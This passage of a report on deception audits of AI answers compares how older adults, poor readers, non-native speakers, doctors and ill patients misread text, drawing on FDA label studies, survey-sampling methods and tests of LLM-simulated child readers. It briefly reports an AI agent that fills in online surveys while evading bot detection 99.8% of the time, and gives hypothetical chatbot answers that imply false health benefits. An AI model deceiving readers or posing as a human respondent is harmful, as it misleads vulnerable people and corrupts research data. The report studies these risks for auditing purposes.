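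The 40% figure comes from only about half of the 32 older participants, and later results were milder. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky reported in 2017 that corrections did not raise belief in a myth above its starting level. But the effect of the corrections faded over time, and it faded more in people over 65. More detailed explanations had a longer-lasting effect. The safer conclusion is that a correction may stop working on older readers within days, whether or not it backfires. An auditor who questions them only straight after the answer will not detect this change.

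### Scams and AI answers

*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites FTC figures showing that American fraud victims in their 60s reported the highest losses in 2024, at $1.18 billion. Losses are a poor measure of comprehension, because older people may have more money to lose and fraudsters target them more often.

Deng and colleagues tested whether practice helps older adults recognize fraud. They assigned 144 older adults in China to one of four groups. One group chatted with a language model that played a scammer, a second tried to talk a simulated victim out of being defrauded, and a third read a scam conversation. All four groups received learning material, and the control group read only that. The first two groups then identified the signs of fraud better than the control group, but the differences had disappeared by a follow-up test. The experiment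 had no younger group, so it can't show whether age makes these signs harder to see.

AI systems can give older adults wrong answers because of how their questions are worded. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, collected 57 real questions about phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 to 87. Many of the questions were long, vague or incomplete. Automated solutions were accurate for 35% of the questions as originally written and for 69% after a language model had rephrased them. An auditor who tests a chatbot only with clearly worded questions may therefore miss wrong answers that older users receive.

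In the same project, 34 older adults rated the solutions to the rephrased questions as highly actionable (94.7%). This shows they thought they could follow the steps, but finding out whether they understood them would require watching them try.

### What lies behind an age difference

Older age is only a rough proxy for what makes an answer misleading. In the experiment on warnings, the older adults scored higher than the younger ones on a vocabulary test (36.1 against 31.6) but still misremembered more claims. They had trouble remembering the label, not understanding the words. *Age Differences in Information Processing* (1986) also raised the possibility that the processing deficits researchers find in older consumers depend on the conditions of the task. Gaeth and Heath's results fit that view.

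Familiarity with technology is a separate factor. Sharifi and colleagues note that older adults often know more words than younger people, but that this advantage rarely extends to technical terms, which they tend to learn late in life. A 75-year-old may understand a chatbot's explanation of a pension rule but misread "your subscription syncs across devices", while a retired software engineer would understand both.

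Who takes part also affects the result. Alberts and Castel recruited older adults online, so all their participants could use a computer. Skurnik and colleagues excluded people with serious medical disorders. Frailer or less experienced people may do worse than either sample. An auditor can separate some of these causes by giving everyone a short vocabulary test, asking how they use technology, and testing some people with the answer in view and others after a delay.

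### How the United States tests drug labels on people who read poorly

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can require companies to test the labels of drugs sold without a prescription. Its regulations say that warnings and directions must be likely to be understood by "the ordinary individual, including individuals of low comprehension". FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how a company should test this:

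1. The company chooses the messages that would do the most harm if people misunderstood them. Before the study begins, it sets a target for the share of people who must understand each one.
2. It recruits a varied sample with few exclusions and gives everyone a short literacy test. The low-literacy group should be large enough to analyse separately and should cover reading levels from fourth to eighth grade.
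3. Participants read a label as close as possible to the final version and may look back at it during the questions, as they could at home.
4. An interviewer asks about invented people. For example, Jennifer's son is eight years old and weighs 52 pounds, so how many teaspoons should she give him?
5. The company reports results for the whole sample and for each literacy group. A message passes only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above the target.

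The usual literacy test is the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), which checks how many of 66 common medical words a person recognises. A score of 60 or less counts as low literacy. REALM doesn't test whether people can use numbers, so the FDA suggests the Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults for labels with doses that depend on weight or age.

The guidance also covers several ways a question can give a false result. If the only choices are "okay" and "not okay", half of all guesses will be right, so the interviewer should also ask "Why did you say that?" People who don't know an answer often choose "talk to a doctor" because it sounds responsible, so the FDA advises against offering it as an option. Offering it would also be a problem in audits of chatbots, since many medical answers end with that advice. The interviewer should read the questions aloud if poor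 readers might understand the label but not the questionnaire.

### What the naloxone study found

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses. To help get the drug sold without a prescription, the FDA wrote a model label and commissioned a test of it, described in its *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*. In 2018, interviewers tested the label on 710 people, including opioid users, their friends and relatives, and teenagers; 237 of the 710 had low literacy. Each person read the label, imagined using the drug on a friend and talked through what they would do, then answered questions about invented situations.

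| Message | Target | Understood, normal literacy | Understood, low literacy | Lower end of interval, low literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 97.9% | 91.6% | 87.3% |
| Give a dose | 85% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 94.7% | 81.4% | 75.9% |
| All three of these steps | 85% | 87.9% | 67.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeat the dose every 2–3 minutes | 85% | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.9% |
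| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 95.1% | 83.1% | 77.7% |
| The drug treats opioid overdoses | 80% | 98.1% | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 98.1% | 87.3% | 82.4% |

The FDA applied its targets to the whole sample, and six of the eight messages passed. Only four would have passed if it had applied the targets to the low-literacy group alone; the instructions to repeat the dose and to stay with the person would have failed. The overall pass rate would have been higher if fewer poor readers had taken part, so it depends partly on recruitment decisions. A deception audit of a text aimed at poor readers should therefore be judged on the low-literacy group's results.

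The gap was small for single facts but large for the full sequence of steps. Almost 95% of poor readers knew to give a dose, but only about two-thirds correctly described checking, giving the dose and calling 911. Small failures on each step add up, and some people knew all the steps but put them in the wrong order. Chatbots often answer with a list of steps, so an auditor should test the whole list as well as each step.

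The size of the gap also depends on how strict the marking is. The table counts answers that the FDA considered "acceptable" as well as fully correct ones, and by that measure the two groups differ by only 5 percentage points on what the drug treats. If only fully correct answers count, the figures are 70.6% and 39.2%, a difference of 31 points. Auditors therefore need to write their marking rules before they see any answers, as the FDA guidance recommends.

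Some wrong answers were less dangerous than they sound. Of the 69 people who failed the message about calling 911, 44 said they would call, but only after waiting to see what happened or whether the person woke up. The FDA's reviewers also checked two later questions and found that 22 of the 69 had mentioned calling 911 in at least one of their answers, so some people had understood the instruction but left it out when they talked through the emergency.

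The study also shows why an auditor should test literacy directly. Of the 185 adults with low literacy, 134 had at least finished high school, and 42 of the 93 adults who had not finished it had normal literacy. Low literacy was also more common among participants aged 65 or older (16 of 31) than among those aged 25 to 34 (30 of 133). The FDA did not choose these people to represent the country, but in a sample like this one, comparing old and young readers would partly mean comparing poor and good readers.

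### Why this is the best model for a deception audit, and where it falls short

Label testing for the FDA meets more of the needs of a group-specific deception audit than any other method in regular use. A legal standard specifies which readers matter, and a test identifies them. The company sets the pass mark in advance and reports the group's results separately, and the FDA uses those results to decide whether the label is good enough. An auditor of AI outputs could keep nearly the whole procedure and test an AI's answer instead of a label.

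The auditor would have to make one change and count false beliefs separately from answers of "I don't know", because, as with the toy disclaimers, people can fail to understand a message without being misled by it.

High scores on single messages can also be falsely reassuring. In a pilot study of a combined contraceptive pill with 163 people, at least 95% understood 10 of the 11 main messages, but only 89% understood that people who had had a blood clot should not take it. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* uses this case to argue that a high average can hide poor understanding of the most important messages. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* adds that when people have to combine several pieces of information, for example to decide whether a drug is suitable for them, they follow labels less well than comprehension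 scores suggest.

People may understand a drug label and still not follow it. The FDA guidance states that comprehension data do not predict behaviour, and companies run separate studies in which people use the drug.

The literacy test can mislead an auditor. For the Korean version of REALM in *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, people rated how well they knew each word on a questionnaire. This is easy to do online, but it relies on people judging their own knowledge accurately. In *Association between health literacy and medication comprehension*, 140 adults completed a health literacy questionnaire and answered questions about package inserts. The overall literacy score had a modest correlation with comprehension (0.395), but the part on functional literacy had almost none (0.087). An auditor who used only that part to find poor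 readers would have picked people who understood the inserts about as well as anyone else.

### Trials of simplified text

Simplifying an answer is the obvious remedy when low-literacy readers misunderstand it, and language models can do this cheaply. The largest test is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a randomised trial at Google by Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues. They gave 4,563 people difficult texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, either in the original or simplified by Google's Gemini model. After each text, people answered two five-option multiple-choice questions.

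Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles. Scores fell by up to about 9 points when people could not look back at the text, but simplification still helped by about 4 points.

Even with the simplified texts, people got more than half of the questions wrong. Guidroz and colleagues report notable gains in accuracy for four subjects, but people also felt more confident on biology and on literature and philosophy, which were not among the four. Greater confidence without better understanding is a bad outcome in a deception audit, because a reader who finds a text hard may at least ask someone else. The trial did not measure literacy, so it can't show whether low-literacy readers gained more or less than average.

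Many developers check simplified text with a formula instead of with readers. The most common one is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The formula counts only words, syllables and sentences. "This pill will cure you" has five one-syllable words and scores −1.8. "This pill will not cure you" has six and scores −1.5. By this measure the false sentence is slightly easier to read than the true one, so a program that rewrites an answer until it reaches a target grade isn't penalized for dropping the "not". Simplifiers can also drop a "may" or a "usually". Guidroz and colleagues guarded against this by having a second model check each rewritten text for lost or distorted claims, including lost nuance.

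Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, built a system that rewrites answers about diabetes. It lowered the average grade level from 7.1 to 4.3. Ten people rated the answers for clarity and trustworthiness, and in 45 of 49 responses they said they would use the system again. The study did not test what they had understood, so they may have trusted answers they misunderstood.

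### Non-native speakers

The studies that measure comprehension best provide little evidence about people with limited English. The FDA guidance gives being unable to read and understand English as an example of an acceptable reason to exclude participants, and the naloxone study excluded such people. Guidroz and colleagues excluded non-native speakers who did not use English as a primary language.

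A literacy test given in English can't distinguish limited health literacy from limited English. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* lists limited English among the factors associated with limited health literacy, but the two are different problems. A Vietnamese engineer may score badly on an English word list yet read medical advice in Vietnamese without difficulty. A translation would help the engineer but not someone who reads poorly in every language.

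Lawrence Bouton tested whether international students understood implied meanings when they arrived at an American university, and retested some of them four and a half years later. He reported in 1994 that the newcomers often interpreted these meanings differently from native speakers, but the gap had largely closed by the second test. In 2010, Roumyana Slabakova studied a simpler inference, from "some" to "not all". Korean learners of English drew it more often in English than Korean speakers did in Korean. Learners may therefore have little trouble with inferences that depend on one common word, and more with those that depend on knowing how people in a country usually talk. Neither researcher tested advertisements or AI answers.

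Missing an implication can make a reader more or less likely to be misled. Suppose a chatbot for a supplement shop writes, "Our customers say they feel sharper. Memory loss affects many people over 65." A fluent reader may conclude that the supplement treats memory loss, while someone who reads slowly, one sentence at a time, may see two unrelated facts and not draw that conclusion. But if the chatbot writes that the supplement "may help some people sleep", the words "may" and "some" make the claim honest, and a reader who skips them will believe too much.

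With invented figures, the misled rates could look like this:

| Answer | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Implies a false benefit | 40% | 25% |
| States a possible benefit with "may" and "some" | 10% | 35% |
| Average | 25% | 30% |

Non-native speakers are much safer than native speakers with one kind of answer and much less safe with the other, but averaging the two makes them look only slightly more vulnerable. The company would need to fix different sentences for each group, so an auditor should report results for false implications and hedges separately. The questions should be in the reader's first language, for the same reason that the FDA recommends interviewers for poor readers.

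### Doctors

The FTC treats doctors as a separate audience because of their specialist knowledge, but that knowledge does not reliably help them spot a seller's false claims. Ziegler, Lew and Singer reported in 1995 on 13 presentations that drug company representatives gave to doctors. Of 106 statements about drugs, 12 were wrong, and all 12 favoured the company's own product. Only 7 of the 27 doctors surveyed afterwards recalled hearing any false statement. The researchers did not test consumers, so the result can't show whether doctors detect more false claims than their patients would.

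In 1982 McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky gave doctors, patients and business students the same figures on two treatments for lung cancer. Some people read how many patients survive, and others read how many die. Surgery, which carries an immediate risk of death, attracted fewer people when the figures described deaths, and the wording swayed doctors as well as patients. All the figures were true, so the wording affected decisions more than it created false beliefs, but a deception audit of a clinical chatbot should check for this effect.

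Tests on doctors need different materials. The naloxone study excluded anyone trained as a health professional, and Guidroz and colleagues excluded people who had studied the subject of the texts, because they can answer from what they already know. A cardiologist who reads a misleading summary of a familiar drug may still give the right answer. An auditor can avoid this by inventing a drug and its trial results.

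### Seriously ill readers

The FTC singles out the terminally ill because of cure claims, and mistaken hopes of a cure are common in this group. Weeks and colleagues (2012) asked 1,193 Americans who had received chemotherapy for advanced lung or colorectal cancer how likely it was to cure them. Chemotherapy can prolong life at that stage but is very unlikely to cure the disease. Yet 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients did not report understanding that a cure was not at all likely. Patients who rated their doctor's communication highly were more likely to be mistaken.

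The survey measured what patients believed, not how they read a particular text, and some may have been expressing hope. If most patients already believe in a cure before they read anything, a high share of false beliefs after reading a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that the answer misled them. An auditor therefore needs a control group that reads a neutral text, and should count only the difference between the groups. An answer can also mislead by leaving the belief in place. For example, a patient may well take the true statement "Chemotherapy can shrink tumours and help you live longer" as confirmation of that belief.

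Drug regulators can test seriously ill people without exposing them to harm. Opill is a contraceptive pill that people with a history of breast cancer should not take, because its hormone may make some tumours grow. Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, interviewed 703 people about the label, including some recruited mainly because they had had breast cancer. Nine of the 14 main messages met the 90% comprehension target, and at least 85% of people understood each of the others. The company also tested whether people with breast cancer would decide against using the pill after reading the label, without requiring anyone to take it. The FDA (2023) treated this as the critical result. An auditor could test a chatbot's answer about a cancer treatment in the same way, by asking patients what someone in their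 position should do next.

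## Surveys and panels: who can be recruited and what a sample must show

An experiment shows how its participants understood a text. To use the result as evidence of deception, an auditor has to show that the participants resemble the target group and that the text caused their mistake. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the scientific manual written for US federal courts, explains to judges how to check both.

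### How a survey becomes evidence

A survey is weak evidence if it questions the wrong people. In one case, a company allegedly misled police departments about its software for handling digital evidence, but the survey questioned people who used photographs in police work and had no influence over which software their department bought. For a chatbot's answer about chemotherapy, the right people to survey are those likely to ask about it, mostly patients and their relatives.

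The auditor then draws a sample from a list or pool that rarely matches the population exactly. If the pool is too broad, the auditor can analyse the relevant people separately, as long as the survey identifies them. It is worse if the pool leaves people out. If a company surveys its chatbot's registered users, it will miss the children who use a parent's account, and the other users' answers can't show how those children read.

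People often choose answers from a list that they would not have volunteered. In a survey Diamond and colleagues cite, 62% picked "to think for themselves" from five options as the most important thing for children to learn, but only 5% gave that answer when they had to supply their own. An auditor should therefore begin with an open question, such as "What did the chatbot tell you?", and ask about the suspected false belief afterwards. Asking about the belief first would suggest an answer to the open question.

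A closed question can create the belief it is meant to measure. The shampoo maker Vidal Sassoon challenged a rival's commercial about tests with more than 900 women, arguing that it falsely implied each woman had tried several brands. Its survey asked how many "different brands" each woman had tried and offered the choices one, two, three, four, and five or more. Of those who answered, 95% chose two or more, but four of the five options were two or more, and the word "different" also suggested more than one brand.

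Open questions also have a weakness, because someone has to classify the answers and people can classify them differently. In a case about Tropicana orange juice, an expert counted 43% of people as believing that the advertisement showed fresh-squeezed juice. The judge read the same answers and counted no more than 15%.

The auditor also needs a control group that sees the same text without the misleading element. The auditor then subtracts the percentage misled in the control group from the percentage misled by the original text. In the guide's example, 40% of the people who saw a commercial believed a false claim, as did 8% of those who saw the control, so the commercial accounts for 32 percentage points. In the earlier example of the game chatbot and the dragon, the right control would be the plain version, which gives a net rate of 40 points. The version with no mention of renewal charges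 would not work, because it could mislead children in the same way as the original.

### How many misled readers are enough

In *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, Preston and Richards (1986) searched the decided cases for how many consumers make up a "significant minority", a phrase the FTC used without giving a number.

| Case | Disputed message | Share of people surveyed | Enough? |
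|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodes Pharmacal, 1952 | An aspirin-based product treats arthritis and similar conditions | 9% | Yes |
| Benrus Watch, 1964 | The price on the ticket is the usual retail price | 14% | Yes |
| Firestone, 1973 appeal | Tyres are safe under all conditions of use | 15% | Yes |
| Firestone, 1972 | Another alleged meaning of the advertising | 1.4% | No |

In the Firestone appeal, the court said it would be hard to overturn the agency's finding if the advertisement misled "15% (or 10%) of the buying public". Most later cases involved much higher shares, such as 62% to 65% in the case against Sun Oil. Suits between competitors fall under a different statute. In 2002, a federal appeals court accepted 15% as enough in one such suit, over the antacid Mylanta.

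An auditor can reasonably treat legal risk as serious once 10% to 15% of the target group is misled. A lower rate can still carry legal risk. The Firestone claims concerned safety, where the FTC demands "scrupulous accuracy", and an AI answer about medicines would probably face the same standard.

The advertising industry has argued for a much higher threshold. It funded a study in which 2,700 people in shopping malls each watched two short television clips and marked six statements about each clip as true or false. They got 30% wrong, including on clips that weren't advertisements. According to Preston and Richards, the industry then argued that if people misunderstand 30% of everything, only errors above 30% should count as deception. An advertisement that misled 40% of viewers would then have a deception rate of 10%, and there would have been no case against Firestone.

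Some people will misunderstand any text, and a control group allows for this better than a fixed 30% does. The 30% is an average over many clips and statements, and people can guess the answers to true-or-false questions. In the guide's example, the background error for the commercial and question tested was only 8%.

Subtracting the control's rate from the answer's rate can also hide harm to a vulnerable group. Suppose an answer misleads 60% of poor readers and its control misleads 45%, while the figures for good readers are 25% and 5%. The net rate is 15 points for poor readers and 20 for good ones, so the answer looks less deceptive for poor readers even though most of them hold the false belief. An auditor should report both the raw and net rates, and should first test the control on poor readers to make sure it is as plain as the company could reasonably have made it.

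### Who is missing from online panels

Most consumer surveys in American advertising cases now use opt-in online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for pay. Lack of internet access explains only a small part of who is missing from these panels. According to Diamond and colleagues, 96% of American adults had access in 2024, including 99% of those under 50 and 90% of those aged 65 or older.

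The large research platforms accept only adults, so their panels don't include children. An auditor can reach children through parents who belong to a panel, but then has to make sure the parents don't help with the answers.

Many more people read poorly than lack internet access. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 in their homes. In its 2023 round, 26% of adults across the participating OECD countries, and 28% in the United States, scored at Level 1 or below in literacy. At best, adults at these levels can cope with short texts in which the information they need is clearly marked. Few of them are likely to sign up for work that consists of reading instructions and questions on a screen.

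The same is true of people who cannot work in the panel's language, and researchers running an English-only panel cannot tell from it how many such people they have missed. According to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, more than 8% of US residents aged five or older speak English less than "very well". To address this problem, the OECD survey gives a short questionnaire in many languages to people who can't manage the main interview.

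The older adults who join panels are usually comfortable with computers. Most panels require people to enter an email address and confirm it by replying to a message. An 80-year-old man who uses a tablet only to look at family photographs counts as having internet access, but he may never complete that process.

Panel members also get a lot of practice at taking studies. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 408 workers on Prolific, a well-regarded research panel, who had made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, or about 1,750 each. Someone who has completed that many studies has learned to look for tricks in a question, which an ordinary reader of a chatbot's answer may not do.

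Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by *weighting*, or counting the answers of underrepresented people more heavily. Weighting can't replace people who never joined. If an auditor counts each 80-year-old member of an online panel twice, 80-year-olds who use computers count for more, but those who don't are still left out. Weighting also doesn't make the sample larger. If 40 people each count as one and a half, the auditor still has the answers of 40 people.

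Diamond and colleagues are less concerned about opt-in panels in experiments with a control group. An unrepresentative sample can still give an accurate estimate of the difference between two randomly assigned versions, unless it lacks people with a trait that changes the size of the effect. This exception is especially important in an audit of vulnerable readers, because reading skill and age often determine whether an answer misleads someone.

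An auditor therefore has to recruit these readers elsewhere, such as in adult reading classes, language schools and clinics, where interviewers can also see who is answering. Courts sometimes worry that researchers who choose where to recruit will pick people who suit their case, so the auditor should write down the recruitment rules before starting.

### AI-generated answers in panels

Some answers in online panels now come from chatbots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, so a coherent answer is no longer proof that a person gave it.

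Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent that can complete one survey might not be able to remain in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, device and behaviour over time. One of these critics works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do, but other research is needed to measure how often this happens.

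Estimates of how many participants use language models to answer surveys differ widely by platform and task. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants from one platform said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found signs of language model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but in over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Their study had only 250 participants in total.

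Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they compared 408 workers' Prolific records with ChatGPT histories the workers had donated. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since most of the workers also used other AI services, or lower, since the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

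About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or thinking tasks, a category that includes reading comprehension. About half involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed-response items, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, so workers faced little financial risk.

Surveys completed entirely by machines also seem to be rare outside Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses showed poor comprehension, so they probably came from simple scripted bots. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood points out that outsiders cannot test the detector.

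Chatbots can lower the measured rate of misled readers, and simple bots can raise it. Suppose the true rate is 20%, but 16% of the responses come from machines. If the machines are chatbots that understand everything, the measured rate will be 0.84 × 20% = 16.8%. If they are simple bots that choose at random among four options, one of which is the false belief, it will be 16.8% + 0.16 × 25% = 20.8%. With 1% contamination, the error is at most one percentage point in either direction, much less than the sampling error in a small panel.

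Using AI to answer surveys may be more common among the groups this report covers, because people who find a text hard have more reason to ask a chatbot to explain it. Detection software may miss these responses. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against AI agents that imitated a whole respondent, although the agents left traces in their behaviour. Testing people in person avoids most of the problem.

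### How many readers each group needs

If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen readers hold a false belief, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With 100 readers and a misled rate of 20%, this gives 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. That range is above the lower figure in the Firestone appeal (10%) but includes the higher one (15%), so a sample of 100 is too small to settle a borderline case.

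The table shows how many people an auditor would have to survey, on average, to find enough members of a group without screening for them first.

| Readers from the group | Margin of error at a 20% misled rate | People to survey if the group is 10% of the population | People to survey if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±12 points | 400 | 2,000 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 4,000 | 20,000 |

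Groups get small quickly when they are defined by more than one trait. If 10% of people are non-native speakers, 20% are over 65 and the two traits are unrelated, only 2% of people are both. Screening questions reduce the number of people who have to read the chatbot's answer, but the auditor still has to contact thousands to find enough people in the group. The auditor can simply ask people their age but has to test their reading ability.

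Adding a control group of equal size doubles the number of readers and makes the result less precise. If the answer misleads 30% of 100 readers and the control misleads 10% of another 100, the net rate is 20 points, but its margin of error is about 11 points instead of 8. These formulas also assume random sampling, so the margins are only approximate for opt-in panels, and they don't account for people who never join.

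### Showing misleading answers to children and ill people

To measure how often an answer misleads people, an auditor has to let it mislead some of them. If an answer misleads 20% of children, a test on 100 children leaves about 20 with a false belief that someone has to correct. Halving the margin of error requires testing 400 children, about 80 of whom would be misled.

US federal rules on human research generally require a parent's permission for a child to take part and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. When a study offers the child no benefit, an ethics board can usually approve it only if the risk is no greater than what the child meets in daily life or at a routine check-up. A study that could leave a child with a false belief about the price of a toy meets that standard, but one that could mislead a child about how many tablets to take might not. The rules apply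 to federally funded research, so a company that pays for tests of its own chatbot may fall outside them.

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, argues that AI increases researchers' duties to participants and that safeguards should match the risk. On that view, a company that tests an AI's health answers on children needs an independent ethics review even if the law doesn't require one.

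Informed consent can interfere with the test, because a reader who knows that an answer is misleading will read it more warily than an ordinary user would. The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets researchers conceal a study's purpose if the study's value justifies it and no other method would work. They may not do this if the study is likely to cause severe emotional distress, and they must explain the deception afterwards. An auditor can avoid most of this concealment by telling participants that some answers may contain mistakes and that an interviewer will go through them at the end. The warning will probably make people more careful, so the measured rate at which they are misled is likely to be too low.

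Explaining afterwards that a claim was false may not be enough for older adults. In Skurnik and colleagues' experiment, they often misremembered corrected claims as true within days. An auditor should therefore give participants the correct fact in writing, without repeating the false claim, and check several days later that they still believe the correct fact.

An auditor should not show seriously ill people a false promise of a cure for their own disease. It is safer to use an invented drug or ask what another patient should do. These tests are less realistic, because patients may seize on hopeful phrases about their own cancer that they would read calmly about a stranger's. An ethical human test may therefore provide only indirect evidence about the most dangerous answers.

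### The case for simulated readers

Simulated readers would remove most of these obstacles. Suppose a company wants to test 1,000 chatbot answers on five groups, with 100 readers per group for each answer. That takes 500,000 readings, or 50,000 people if each person reads ten answers. Prolific has about 102,000 active workers in the United States, and most of them wouldn't belong to the right groups. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed its model. A language model can produce that many readings far more quickly and cheaply each time.

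Simulation also exposes nobody to harm. An auditor can show a wrong dose to a simulated eight-year-old or a false cure to a simulated cancer patient, which no responsible ethics board would allow with real children or patients. Even an inaccurate simulation can be useful for rehearsing a study. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues describe how researchers use language models to find ambiguous questions before real people see them. An auditor might also use simulated data to reduce the number of human readers needed.

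Replacing people with simulated respondents, however, is the riskiest of the main uses of AI that the task force considered. Ordinary online panels are still fairly cheap, so simulation saves the most money on people who are expensive to reach, and the task force suspects that models imitate those people least accurately. A commentary from QUT, an Australian university, raises a similar concern about groups that appear little in online data. It reports that one model predicted survey results well across most American demographic groups but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

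The ethical advantage of simulated readers also depends on their accuracy. Suppose an answer passes a simulated test but misleads 45% of ten-year-olds. With the simulation, 100 children avoid a test that their parents had agreed to and after which someone would have corrected the mistake. But every child who later asks the chatbot that question gets the same misleading answer, without a parent's permission or anyone to correct it.

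## Simulated readers checked against real reading scores

A simulated reader is useful to an auditor only if it makes the same mistakes as the people it stands for. Researchers can check this by giving a model and a group of real people the same text and questions. School reading tests work well for this because every question has a known answer and many pupils take them. These tests measure comprehension, not whether a text misleads, since a pupil who picks a wrong answer may only be guessing. But a model that can't imitate a child's ordinary reading mistakes is unlikely to imitate the mistakes caused by a misleading AI output.

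### Six models in the role of a Norwegian fifth-grader

The most useful check for an auditor is *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026), which uses 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, aged about 8 to 11. In a 45-minute session, each pupil repeatedly chose one of two short texts and answered questions about it, finishing about seven texts on average. The 750 questions covered 156 texts. Most were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and 44 asked the pupil to tick every correct box and no others. One question, about a text on unusual New Year's traditions, asked which colour of underwear people in Brazil should wear to wish for love: yellow, red or green.

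Balog and Bakken split the school classes into two halves. They compared the simulations with the first half, which had 1,198 pupils, and used the second half to measure how closely one group of real pupils matches another. For each pupil in the first half, a model answered the same questions that pupil had answered. The persona prompt described a fifth-grade student in Norway taking a reading test, told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the student "may not always answer correctly".

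| Compared with the first half of the pupils (68.7% correct) | Answers correct | Divergence of scores (0 is best) | Item correlation (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 | 0.326 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.315 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.290 |
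| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.246 |

The real pupils got 31.3% of their answers wrong, and the models simulating them got between 1.5% and 4.4% wrong. An auditor who trusted the simulated pupils would underestimate the error rate by a factor of 7 to 21. This over-comprehension was stable, as the figures hardly changed when Balog and Bakken repeated the test, and two of the models still scored above 96% when the prompt was in Norwegian. In both of the company families they tested, the more capable model was less like a child. This was true of GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-4o-mini, and of Gemini-3.7-Flash compared with a cheaper Gemini model.

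### Why random guessing looked more like a child

The table's middle column gives the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares two whole sets of scores instead of two averages. Suppose someone draws a test paper at random from a pile containing equal numbers from real and simulated pupils. The divergence measures how much the paper's score reveals about which kind of pupil it came from. It is 0 if each score is equally common in both groups, and 1 if the groups have no scores in common, since any score then identifies the kind of pupil.

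To calculate it, a researcher sorts the scores into bands. If *p* is the share of real pupils in a band, *q* is the share of simulated ones and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ × Σ *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *m*) + ½ × Σ *q* log₂(*q* ÷ *m*),

where Σ means adding up over all the bands. The following figures are invented:

| Score | Real pupils | Persona | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
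| 50% to 90% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Over 90% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Divergence from the real pupils | 0 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The guesser scores better than the persona because it overlaps with real pupils in the two lower bands, which hold most of the pupils, while the persona overlaps with them only in the top band.

Similarly, in the real data, random guessing had a lower divergence than all six personas, although its average was further from the pupils' average than any persona's. Guessers' scores vary a good deal by luck and overlap with those of weak readers, while the personas' scores bunched near 100%.

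The guesser is useful as a minimum standard, because a method that costs money and needs a language model should at least beat a program that has never seen the text. Persona prompting did not beat the guesser on this measure with any of the six models.

### Whether the same questions are hard

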